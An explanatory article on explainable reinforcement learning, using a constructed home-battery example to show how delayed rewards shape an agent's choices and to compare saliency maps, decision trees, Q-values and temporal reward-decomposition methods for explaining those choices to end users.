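# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Decisions Whose Benefits Come Later

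## How an agent comes to act now for a later benefit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The best-known examples include AlphaGo, which plays Go, and programs that play Atari video games. Such a program often accepts a loss now to make a larger gain possible later, much as a chess player gives up a pawn for a better position. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that aims to make these decisions understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field.

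Decisions whose benefits come later are hard to explain because the reason for the action lies in events that have not happened yet, and a person watching at the moment of decision sees only the disadvantages. Such a decision has a delayed rationale, meaning that the program chooses the action for its later effects rather than its immediate reward. Explaining the decision first requires knowing how those later effects influence it.

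### A constructed example: the home battery

The following example is constructed, and its prices and probabilities come from no real tariff.

A reinforcement-learning program controls a house's battery. It can fill the battery only at hour 0, which takes 5 kWh and costs £1.00 at £0.20 per kWh. At hour 4 the house needs 5 kWh, which a full battery covers. The price at that hour is £0.40 per kWh with probability 0.8 and £0.15 with probability 0.2, so a house with an empty battery pays £2.00 on most days and £0.75 on the others. For simplicity, storage loses no energy, the house uses no other electricity in between, and nothing after hour 4 counts.

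At hour 0 the program fills the battery. The householder sees that it has just spent £1.00 on electricity that nobody is using.

### The terms, and the calculation behind the decision

The agent is the program that makes the choices. The state is the information it uses to make a choice, here the hour and the charge in the battery. An action is an option available in that state. At hour 0, the actions are fill and wait. After each action the agent receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In the example, the reward is the negative of the money paid in that hour, so filling brings −1.00 at once and waiting brings 0. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify one action for each state or give each action a probability.

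The agent's task is to find a policy that earns a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Chance affects the return, since nobody knows at hour 0 what electricity will cost at hour 4. The agent therefore works with an average over the possible futures. The Q-value of an action is the expected return after taking that action in the current state and following the policy from then on. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it:

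Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, rₜ is the reward t steps later, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes. When people write that an agent "expects" something, they usually mean this kind of average.

In the battery example, let γ be 0.99 per hour. The average bill at hour 4 with an empty battery is 0.8 × £2.00 + 0.2 × £0.75 = £1.75. Discounting over four hours multiplies this by 0.99⁴, or 0.9606.

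| Action at hour 0 | Reward at hour 0 | Average reward at hour 4 | The same after discounting | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Wait | 0 | −1.75 | −1.68 | −1.68 |

The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. Both Q-values are negative because electricity costs money either way, but filling has the higher one, −1.00, so the agent fills. It would have waited if it had considered only the immediate reward, which makes this a clear example of a delayed rationale.

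A sound decision can still lose money on a given day, so one such loss is not evidence that the agent made a mistake. With probability 0.2, the price at hour 4 falls to £0.15, and the householder has paid £1.00 for electricity that she could have bought for £0.75. She loses 25p on such a day but saves £1.00 on the other days, so she saves 75p a day on average, before discounting.

### What the discount factor does to the choice

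Murphy describes two purposes for the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite when a task has no end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also puts more weight on rewards that come soon, which generally encourages the agent to reach its goals faster. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward.

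A discount factor of 1 can also cause a problem, because it can leave the agent with no reason to collect a reward sooner rather than later. Murphy shows this with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. From the middle square, a step towards the reward and a step away from it have the same Q-value, since the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step towards the reward has the higher Q-value.

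With the same house, prices and forecast, the agent's choice in the battery example depends on γ. Filling the battery is better when £1.00 is less than £1.75 × γ⁴, which requires γ⁴ to exceed 0.571. The agent therefore fills the battery if γ is above about 0.87 and waits if it is below.

We can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the whole interaction ends at the next step, which helps us judge whether a given γ is reasonable. An agent with γ = 0.99 then has around 100 steps ahead of it on average, and one with γ = 0.87 has around eight. At γ = 0.87, the agent is already indifferent between filling and waiting for the evening price, even though eight hours is twice as long as that wait.

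As Murphy points out, the designer chooses both the discount factor γ and the reward function, and both have to reflect the behaviour people want from the agent. The discount factor does not describe how the householder values her money. With γ at 0.99 an hour, a pound at the same time tomorrow counts for 79p today, and few people discount their electricity bill so steeply. An explanation may therefore have to mention a design choice as well as a price forecast.

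### How a late reward reaches an early action

The constructed example supplies all its probabilities, so anyone can work out the Q-values by hand. An agent in a real house has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, a standard method for this, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects one of them after each step. Saulières writes the rule as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

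After taking action a in state s, the agent receives the reward r and arrives in the next state s′. It takes the highest estimate for any action in s′, discounts it by one step and adds r. It then moves its old estimate for taking a in s towards this result, by a fraction set by the learning rate α.

Suppose that all estimates start at zero and the agent waits. On the first day, hours 0 to 3 bring no reward and lead to states with estimates of zero, so their estimates don't change. At hour 4 the bill arrives, and the estimate for that hour with an empty battery drops. On the next day that the agent waits, the estimate for hour 3 drops too, because hour 3 leads to a state whose estimate is now lower. The effect of the bill moves back one hour each time and reaches the action "wait" at hour 0 on the fifth such day. After many days, and with a small learning rate, the estimates settle near −1.75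 for hour 4, then −1.73, −1.72 and −1.70 for the hours before it, and −1.68 for waiting at hour 0. The updates pass back only a number, without the hour of the bill or the tariff behind it.

In other methods, the agent or a simulator plays the situation through to the end, adds up the discounted rewards, and averages the totals over many attempts. A rollout is a simulated continuation from the current state under the agent's policy. Murphy notes that totals vary a good deal between rollouts because each is a sum of many random rewards. Even in the small battery example, a rollout that begins with waiting returns either −1.92 or −0.72, while the expected return is −1.68.

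Researchers call the general difficulty the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as the challenge of associating actions with their long-term consequences, and treats it as learning, from finite experience, how much an action influences an outcome. According to the survey, most decision problems give late, noisy feedback with little or no information about causes. The battery is an easy case, with one choice and one bill four steps later. If dozens of choices lie between an action and its effect, the agent can credit the wrong one. Its Q-values are then wrong, and even an accurate explanation of its decision will describe a mistake. This is one reason users need to see the expected benefit itself, and not just an assurance that there is one.

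### Agents without a table of Q-values

Many agents use policy-based methods, which directly adjust the policy to make actions that lead to a higher return more likely, rather than choosing actions by comparing Q-values. These methods also aim for a high expected return, so a late benefit can shape the policy just as it shapes a Q-value. The numbers available for inspection after training depend on the method. In Murphy's overview of popular methods, REINFORCE learns only a policy, A2C learns a policy and a value for each state, and soft actor-critic learns a policy and Q-values. Comparing filling with waiting under REINFORCE therefore requires estimating the value of both actions, for instance from rollouts. Some agents also have a two-level policy, where the upper level picks a subtask and the lower level carries it out.

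Searching for a later benefit won't explain an action that an agent takes to explore. While it is learning, it has to try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are. A common rule is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and two actions to choose from, the agent takes the worse-looking one 5% of the time. If the battery stays empty because of such a random choice, the correct explanation is that the agent was experimenting.

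### Who asks, and what the question is

An end user is someone with no training in reinforcement learning who uses the agent or is affected by it. The householder, for example, cannot open the program and read its estimates, and reading them would help her little.

Even specialists may not see the reason for a move by looking at it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) describes AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised the commentators and turned the game in the program's favour. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. Everyday users cannot do this, and Dazeley and colleagues conclude that systems meant for them must be able to provide explanations.

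They also argue that these explanations should differ from those for an image classifier. A classifier handles each image on its own, whereas an agent's present state depends partly on its earlier actions, and its reward may arrive only after many actions. An explanation of an agent's decision can therefore draw on the chain of states and actions, which has no counterpart in classification.

Explanations differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the agent filled the battery today. A global explanation describes the whole policy. If the price at hour 0 changed from day to day, a global explanation of the battery agent might be that it fills the battery whenever electricity costs less than about 34p per kWh, which is the average evening price of 35p after four hours of discounting. Saulières adds an intermediate level, which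 explains a particular sequence of interactions, and notes that an explanation of a single action can follow from a policy that people can read, such as a set of rules. The 34p rule would be useful to the householder over a month, but it does not give her the reason for today's decision, because she would still have to ask where the 34p comes from.

The user may ask why the agent acted as it did, as in "Why did it fill the battery?" She may also ask why it did not take another action, as in "Why did it not wait and buy the electricity this evening?" That other action is called the foil, and an explanation that compares the chosen action with a foil is contrastive. Dazeley and colleagues, drawing on Miller's work on how people explain things to each other, count contrastive explanation among the key areas of human explanation.

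A plain "why" question often has an unspoken foil too. If the householder means "why fill the battery rather than wait?", the answer is a comparison of £1.00 now with an average of £1.75 later. If she means "why now, and not at hour 2?", comparing costs won't help her, because the agent cannot fill the battery at hour 2 and so has no Q-value for doing it then. The explainer has to find out which foil she means, or guess and say so.

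### What the householder can do with the answer

The householder has to decide whether to leave the agent alone, so she wants to know what the £1.00 is for, when she will get the benefit and how likely it is.

To accept the decision with good reason, she needs the evening price and its probability, so that she can check the decision against her own view of the market. She doesn't have to agree with the agent's estimate of 0.8, because filling remains the better action as long as the probability of the high price is above about 0.23.

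She can override it, which makes sense when she knows something that is missing from the agent's state. Suppose the family may be out tonight, in which case nobody will need the 5 kWh, and any leftover charge is worth nothing. At γ = 0.99, waiting is better if the chance that they will be home is below about 60%. An explanation that mentions the evening demand, and not only the current price and the battery's charge, gives her a cue to consider this. It has to reach her before the agent spends the money in hour 0.

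The householder can also change the settings, if the system lets her. Suppose a second agent is identical except that its designer has set γ to 0.80. It values the evening bill at only £0.72 and waits every day, which costs the household 75p a day on average. She would have to override this agent daily, but if she learns that it gives too little weight to the evening, she can have γ corrected instead.

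## Why the current state and action do not show the reason

The householder wants to know why the agent spent £1.00 at hour 0. A state-action explanation is the easiest answer to produce, and it cites only features of the current state, the chosen action and its score. Three common kinds are a map of influential inputs, a rule based on current readings and a list of Q-values. Each can describe the battery agent accurately without mentioning the evening bill.

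### A map of influential inputs

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. For an agent that plays a video game, it usually looks like a heat map laid over the screen. One way to make one is to alter one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes.

The battery agent has two inputs, the hour and the charge. With an empty battery, filling scores 0.68 higher than waiting. If we change only the charge, to half full, filling costs £0.50, waiting leads to an average discounted bill of £0.84, and the lead shrinks to 0.34. The charge therefore has a large influence. So does the hour, because the agent can fill the battery only at hour 0. The map would show that the decision depended strongly on the battery's charge and on the time.

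That is true, but it leaves out the evening price. No map of this agent's inputs could show that price, because it isn't an input. The agent learned about it from past bills. If the designer added a price forecast to the inputs, the map could highlight the forecast, but the householder still wouldn't know whether the price was likely to rise or fall, or how a full battery would help.

People tend to supply the missing reason themselves. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a ball that gets through a gap, or tunnel, in the wall can score quickly from behind it. Saliency maps of trained agents often highlight the area around a tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that the agent aims at tunnels. People have inferred this reason, which depends on a later benefit, from a map of the current screen.

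Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the game to test whether the highlight on the tunnel shows that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. The highlight did not follow when they mirrored the wall of bricks, or when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The agent may still have learned something about tunnels in their usual place, but the general claim fails. They also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers, all based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses separately.

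Despite this result, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the tunnel story as an example of a strategy that saliency maps exposed, although they also object that the maps do not account for the agent's plan, its current goal or outside events. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites an earlier study in which saliency maps added little to people's understanding of an agent's behaviour.

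### A rule on current readings

A decision tree is a series of questions about the inputs that ends in an action. For the battery agent, the tree could be the single rule "If it is hour 0 and the battery is empty, fill it." The householder could use this rule to predict the agent's choice every day, but the rule would be the same if the agent were filling the battery by mistake.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) takes a more favourable view, arguing that decision trees give end users better insight into why an agent selects an action. The trees do show which conditions trigger an action, but those conditions can be far from the reason for it, as the example of a real battery shows.

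Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained agents to run the battery of an office building with solar panels. Their best agent charges the battery at night, when demand is low, so that the building can use it in the morning rather than buy from the grid. This explanation comes from the researchers' own examination of the agent's behaviour. The decision tree they fitted to the agent does not include the later benefit. The tree discharges the battery if the charge is above 90%, and otherwise considers the battery's power, the current price, a price forecast for the next 30 minutes and the humidity.

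These readings don't include the morning's demand, and the agent's forecasts reach only one hour ahead. The humidity would puzzle most owners. It may stand in for the time of day, which isn't a listed input, although Butt and colleagues don't discuss this. When they retrained the agent without humidity, the total reward on test data fell from 568.49 to 32.5. An input can therefore matter a great deal to an agent without helping its owner understand the purpose of an action.

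The tree is also a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent. When it controlled the battery, it earned 29.34, about 5% of the agent's total. Part of the loss may arise because the tree can only choose to charge, idle or discharge, while the agent sets the exact current. Butt and colleagues attribute the loss to the agent's more complex behaviour, including charging in anticipation of later needs. They suggest that the trees could help a layperson but did not test them on people.

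A well-worded rule can hint at the reason for a decision. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a decision tree controls a home battery directly, so the rule describes the controller exactly. The battery charges when the price is close to the day's minimum and otherwise helps the house run on its own energy. Because the rule compares the current price with prices at other hours, an owner can guess that electricity will cost more later. She still doesn't learn when she will use the stored electricity or how much she will save.

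### A list of Q-values

Unlike a rule based on current readings, Q-values include later effects. The householder would see "fill: −1.00, wait: −1.68" and could tell that the agent rates filling higher. The first number matches the money just spent, but the second matches no bill she could receive, because the evening electricity costs either £2.00 or £0.75. It combines the size of the bill, its probability and the delay into one figure, and she cannot separate them.

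In one comparison condition of *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent in a grid could go up or down, and users saw an explanation that gave an average Q-value of 9.84 for the route up and 9.66 for the route down. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) that such numbers let people compare how much the agent prefers each action but do not show the advantages and disadvantages behind the preference.

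They also hide when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can take one of two routes. The upper route leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points. The lower route passes four coins worth 1 point each. The first step brings no reward on either route, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The chest arrives after four steps of delay, and the coins after one, two, three and four steps:

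Q(up) = 4 × 0.95⁴ = 4 × 0.8145 = 3.258

Q(down) = 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 0.950 + 0.903 + 0.857 + 0.815 = 3.524 (the terms shown are rounded)

The Q-values look similar, at 3.26 and 3.52 when rounded to two decimals, and the undiscounted total is 4 on both routes. But the choice of route could matter to the drone's owner. If she had to recall the drone after its first coin, she would have 1 point from the lower route and nothing from the upper one.

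A Q-value is the agent's estimate of its total future reward, so a Q-value of 3.26 does not show that the agent expects to reach a chest. The same number could come from an immediate reward of 3.26 or, after discounting, from a 50% chance of 8 points four steps later. Towers and colleagues note that the Q-value is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, but the sum alone does not show what those rewards are, so they train the agent to predict each step's reward separately.

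Many users also don't know what a Q-value is. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked non-experts to rate explanations of a robot's actions. Participants rated explanations based on the probability of success higher than technical ones based on Q-values, and agreed with each other more about them. The ratings measure which explanations people like, which may not be the ones that help them understand.

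### A test for a delayed rationale

Q-values are more useful to the person preparing the explanation, who can use them to check whether a decision has a delayed rationale. The check compares the chosen action with the foil in two ways. The immediate gap is the expected reward of the action in this step minus that of the foil. The Q-value gap is the Q-value of the action minus that of the foil. Because a Q-value includes the immediate reward, subtracting the immediate gap leaves the contribution of later effects:

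later effects = Q-value gap − immediate gap

The decision has a delayed rationale if the Q-value gap is positive and the immediate gap is zero or negative.

| Decision | Immediate gap | Q-value gap | Later effects | Delayed rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at γ = 0.99: fill, not wait | −1.00 | +0.68 | +1.68 | Yes |
| Drone at γ = 0.95: down, not up | 0 | +0.27 | +0.27 | Yes |
| Battery at γ = 0.80: wait, not fill | +1.00 | +0.28 | −0.72 | No |

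For the householder's battery, later effects add 1.68, which makes the chosen action better overall than the alternative. An explanation restricted to hour 0 would show only that the choice looks £1.00 worse. The agent with γ at 0.80 waits because waiting saves £1.00 immediately. If both gaps are negative, the agent does not rate the action above the foil, and the explainer should look for another cause, such as exploration.

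The result depends on what counts as one step. Suppose the battery agent made one decision a day and received the whole day's cost as a single reward. Filling the battery would then give a reward of −1.00 and waiting would give −1.75 on average, so the immediate gap would be +0.75. The test would detect no delayed rationale, although the householder would wait just as long for her saving. In an explanation for her, "immediate" should mean what she can see at the time.

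A designer can also hide a delayed reason in the reward function. If the agent received a bonus of 1.20 for filling the battery at hour 0, filling would be ahead by 0.20 immediately, even though the designer added the bonus only because of the evening price. Because the test uses the agent's own estimates, it can show that a decision relies on later effects, but not whether those effects will happen.

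### Causes outside the current step

Dazeley and colleagues call an explanation of how an input affected an output "zero-order" because it leaves out the purpose of the action. They think most research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents still produces explanations of this kind. Explaining how an action affects the outcome involves predicting what comes next.

Gajcin and Dusparic make a similar case with a small grid world. The agent has to pick up a key of any colour, then find and open the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, where the agent risks a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, there are three reasonable answers. One is that it picked up the blue key earlier, so it needs the blue lock. Another is that the lock is some steps away in that direction. The third is that it is taking the fastest route, across the ice, because it prefers speed to safety.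 The first answer refers to the past, the second to the future and the third to a trade-off between two objectives.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied what people include when they explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty participants watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. A third of them received no explanations, a third received state-action explanations, and a third received causal explanations. Everyone then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation in their own words. Each participant did this eight times, producing 240 explanations in total, which the researchers labelled by the ideas they contained.

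Participants mentioned the agent's actions and features most often. The third most frequent label was "temporal", which the researchers used for references to the agent's future actions. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". Participants used causal language even when they had received no explanation or only state-action explanations. According to the paper, none of eleven earlier explanation methods included this temporal element.

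The study's design may have encouraged such answers, because participants had to predict the agent's next action just before they wrote. The introduction's claim that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action is also too strong, since such references ranked third. Still, people who were free to write anything often mentioned what the agent would do next, which a state-action explanation leaves out.

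Watching an agent does not seem to prompt most people to mention that it considers the future. Anderson and colleagues had 124 non-experts study an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars that split each Q-value by type of reward, some saw both and some saw neither. Participants then described how the agent made decisions. Only 13 mentioned that it considers future situations when choosing an action, and nine of those had seen the reward bars. The experimenters had introduced the bars as predictions of the agent's future score, which may have prompted some of those answers. Other participants may have understood that the agent considers the future without mentioning it.

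### If the state determines the action, what is missing?

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent can therefore choose as well as possible knowing only the current state, without the earlier history. This raises a serious objection to everything above, because a full account of the current state would seem to explain the action completely.

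The objection deals with part of the grid-world example. If the state records that the agent is holding the blue key, an explanation can cite the key without mentioning when the agent picked it up. The objection works less well when the reason for an action lies in the future. Suppose the householder's supplier changes the tariff, and the probability of the high evening price drops from 0.8 to 0.1. The average evening bill with an empty battery falls to about £0.88, so filling the battery for £1.00 is now a mistake. An agent trained on the old tariff would still fill it at hour 0. The state is unchanged, and the saliency map, the rule and even the Q-values stay the same until the agent learns from new bills.

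All three explanations would therefore look the same whether the decision was sound or mistaken. Someone who knows the current state and the policy can predict that the agent will fill the battery, but whether that is a good choice depends on the evening price. The householder can judge the choice only if the explanation mentions that price.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that a causal model of the environment can show why an action would be a good idea without showing why the agent chose it. An explainer could find a later benefit for almost any action and present it as the reason, but a benefit explains the choice only if it influenced the agent. When an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, its estimates of later rewards directly influence that choice.

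At hour 0 the battery agent compares two stored numbers without predicting the evening, so "It filled the battery because it foresees an expensive evening" claims too much. Dazeley and colleagues write that an agent without a model of its environment learns something more like a habit than a goal. A more accurate explanation would be "On past days when the battery was empty at hour 4, the electricity cost £1.75 on average." This still gives the later effect, and a householder who knows about the new tariff can see that the figure is out of date.

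### When a state-action explanation is enough

An explanation based on the current state and action leaves out little when the benefit is one step away. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes a robot that moves between rooms and can reach its goal with a single action. The paper predicts that explanations using either Q-values or probabilities of success will make more sense to users in this situation. It describes its test as a proof of concept and calls for further experiments with people.

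A state-action explanation also suits questions about which information the agent uses, because the current state contains that information. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Breakout agent trained on screens with added pixels that hinted at the right move. The researchers showed 31 students videos of this agent and a normal one. Without saliency maps, most students thought the agent with the hints was following the ball, but with the maps, about two thirds recognised that it was attending to the hints.

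The user may also know the later part already. A householder who has studied her tariff only needs to be told that the battery charges when electricity is near its cheapest. Dazeley and colleagues argue that when an agent has one fixed goal that everyone knows, there is no need to explain that an action serves it. But knowing the goal is often not enough. The householder may know that the agent is meant to lower her bill and still not see how spending £1.00 on unused electricity helps.

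Finally, some people only need to check that an agent stays within a limit. Butt and colleagues suggest using their extracted rules to verify before deployment that an agent respects the battery's charging limits. A rule about the current charge suits that purpose. If the rule comes from a surrogate, though, the installer must also check the agent itself, because the surrogate and the agent can choose different actions.

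## Finding out when the agent expects its rewards

The two Q-values in the battery example, −1.00 for filling and −1.68 for waiting, don't show when the costs fall. A schedule would be more useful to the householder, showing a cost of £1.00 now if the agent fills the battery, or an average of £1.75 at hour 4 if it waits. Two methods produce such schedules for agents whose Q-values nobody could work out by hand. Temporal Reward Decomposition changes the agent so that it predicts each future reward separately. Temporal Policy Decomposition leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model to predict what follows each action.

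### A list of rewards in place of one number

In Temporal Reward Decomposition, Towers and colleagues replace the single Q-value of an action with a list of N + 1 numbers. The first N entries are the expected rewards at delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 steps, each multiplied by its discount. The last entry, the remainder, is the expected discounted sum of all rewards after that:

E[r₀], γE[r₁], γ²E[r₂], …, remainder

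These entries add up to the ordinary Q-value, because a Q-value is the average of a sum, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the rewards depend on one another. The agent can therefore add up each list and take the action with the highest total, as before. It has to learn the list, because the Q-value alone doesn't determine it.

For the battery, with γ = 0.99 and N = 5, the lists are as follows.

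| Action at hour 0 | Hour 0 | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.68 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Fill minus wait | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.68 | 0 | +0.68 |

The bottom row contains the two figures from the test for a delayed rationale, an immediate gap of −1.00 and later effects of +1.68. It also shows that the whole later effect arrives at hour 4. Dividing −1.68 by the four-hour discount of 0.9606 gives −1.75, which the householder would recognise as an average bill.

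She can use the expected time of the reward to decide whether to intervene. Until hour 4 she is £1.00 worse off than if the agent had waited, so if an electrician is coming at hour 3 to disconnect the battery, she should stop the agent from filling it.

### How the agent learns the list

In ordinary Q-learning, the estimate for a late bill moves back one hour at a time as a single number that doesn't record when the bill is due. Towers and colleagues keep the timing by shifting the list. After each step, the agent takes the list for the best action in the next state, multiplies it by γ, and moves every entry one position later, because a reward two steps away from the next state is three steps away from the present one. The agent then puts the reward it has just received in the first position and adds the entry that no longer fits at the end to the remainder.

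With an empty battery, the list for hour 4 begins with −1.75. The list for hour 3 is 0, −1.73, followed by zeros, and the list for hour 2 is 0, 0, −1.72, followed by zeros. In the list for hour 0, the bill is fifth, at −1.68, so its place in the list shows how far away it is.

The loss, the error that training reduces, is the average squared difference between matching entries in the old list and the shifted one. Towers and colleagues first tried the simpler method of training only on the sum of the entries, but the agent did not learn the right list. One would expect this, because the total stays the same when the list puts the bill at the wrong hour.

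Each extra step of foresight needs another output from the agent's neural network, unless each entry in the list covers a group of w steps. The list then reaches N × w steps ahead with the same number of outputs. Thirty steps, for example, fit into 30 single entries or six groups of five. Grouping makes the timing less precise. With w = 2, the battery's evening bill would fall into a group for hours 4 and 5, and the householder could not tell which hour it belonged to. For implementing the grouped version, the description of the shift is more reliable than the printed formulas, because one of the sums runs over w + 1 rewards instead of w.

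### The Atari agents

Towers and colleagues took published agents for the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man and retrained them with the longer output. The new agent first learned from the old agent's stored experience and then played the game itself, with a term in the loss that pulled its choices towards the old agent's. The team varied N from 4 to 25 and w from 1 to 6, and no setting lowered the scores much.

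With N = 25, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout (the original scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (originally 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (originally 2,433). These figures come from a single training run per game. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because it involved consulting the old agent. Since larger values of N had caused no loss, Towers and colleagues used N = 40 for the explanations.

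In these games the agents receive a reward of either 0 or 1 at each step, so the expected reward at a step is also the probability of getting a reward of 1. In one Space Invaders scene, the list showed likely rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, a third spread over steps 23 and 24, and a fourth spread over steps 30 to 40. Someone who had never seen the game could tell that rewards come every eight or nine steps and that their timing becomes less certain further ahead.

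The lists also let us compare an action with a foil. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues compared firing now with doing nothing. Expected reward peaked earlier for firing than for doing nothing, and after the peaks the two lists agreed. The choice therefore affected when the agent would score but hardly affected how much. Towers and colleagues suggest that an agent that does not fire now will probably fire a step or so later.

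They also drew a separate saliency map for each predicted reward. For a reward one step ahead in Breakout, the map highlighted the ball, and for a reward 40 steps ahead it put more weight on the bricks. These maps fit how the game works, but they are hypotheses that still need testing, as the moved tunnels showed.

### Which agent does the list explain?

The list comes from the retrained agent. The original agent computed only one number per action, with no parts that correspond to the list's entries. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) suggests that the retrained agent could replace the original or, because the two have similar Q-values and scores, be used to explain it.

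The first use is safer. If the retrained agent runs the battery, it chooses by adding up the entries, so the −1.68 at hour 4 is part of the total it used to choose the action. This meets the requirement that a benefit can be cited as the reason for an action only if it influenced the agent.

In the second use, the retrained agent stands in for the original. Two agents can expect similar total rewards but at different times, as the drone's two routes showed, and a small difference in Q-values can reverse a close decision. Some of the 13% difference in the Ms. Pac-Man scores may be due to chance, but its size suggests that the two agents do not always play alike. An explainer should at least confirm that both agents choose the same action in the state in question and tell the user which agent the prediction comes from.

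### Predicting chosen events

A company may be unable or unwilling to retrain an agent that already works. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) keep the agent's policy fixed and train a separate explainer for it. The explainer predicts expected future outcomes, meaning the expected value of a chosen quantity, or the probability of a chosen event, a given number of steps ahead.

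The quantity can be the reward or something else, such as whether an event happens. To predict an event, one defines an indicator function that equals 1 at each step where the event happens and 0 at every other step. Its average at a given step is the probability that the event happens at that step. For example, if an event happens at step 4 in 80 of 100 continuations, the indicator for step 4 averages 0.8.

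For the householder, a useful event to predict is paying £2.00 for electricity. After waiting, the probability of this event is 0.8 at hour 4 and zero at the other hours. After filling, it is zero at every hour. A second indicator, for a bill of £0.75, gives a probability of 0.2 at hour 4 after waiting. These predictions show the size of each possible bill separately from its probability, while the average of £1.75 combines the two.

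The explainer has to use a discount factor (γ) of 1 for such predictions, whatever the agent uses. With γ = 0.99, an event certain to happen in 18 steps would appear to have a probability of 0.83. In their experiments, Ruggeri and colleagues use explainers with γ = 1 to explain a policy with γ = 0.99.

### Learning one horizon at a time

The explainer learns by fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning, a method that De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed to make training more stable. It keeps a separate estimate for each horizon h, where horizon 1 covers only the immediate reward, horizon 2 covers the next two rewards, and so on. For the actions of a fixed policy, the rule is:

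Qₕ(s, a) ← Qₕ(s, a) + α(r + γQₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₕ(s, a))

Here a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state s′, and Q₀ is always zero. For example, the five-step estimate from the current state is the reward just received plus the four-step estimate from the next state. Predicting an event uses the indicator in place of the reward r.

De Asis and colleagues point out that subtracting the estimate for one horizon from the estimate for the next isolates the reward expected at a single step. If the battery agent waits at hour 0, the estimates for horizons 1 to 4 are all zero, and with γ = 1 the estimate for horizon 5 is −1.75. The difference of −1.75 between the last two estimates is the bill, which arrives four steps after hour 0, not five.

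It is easy to miscount steps here, and Ruggeri and colleagues are inconsistent, with some sums stopping one step before h and others including step h. Anyone who copies the formulas should choose one convention and test it on a case with a known date. An error of one step would lead the householder to expect her bill at the wrong hour.

The next action a′ also has to come from the agent's own policy. De Asis and colleagues describe a second version of their method that chooses actions by finding the best one for each horizon separately. With a horizon of four hourly steps, the evening bill falls outside the horizon and the best action is to wait. A schedule built that way would combine the behaviour of different agents, one for each horizon.

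### Describing the action the agent did not take

The householder's foil is to wait, but a trained agent never waits at hour 0, so its own record contains no day that shows what happens after waiting. An explainer that learned only from this record could give a detailed account of filling but no account of waiting.

The solution is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from experience that a different policy produced. The explainer needs some days on which the agent waited, for example because it was still exploring. It then learns what follows if the agent waits once and returns to its normal policy. The explanation should therefore be worded to show that the prediction for a foil is about waiting this time, not about always waiting.

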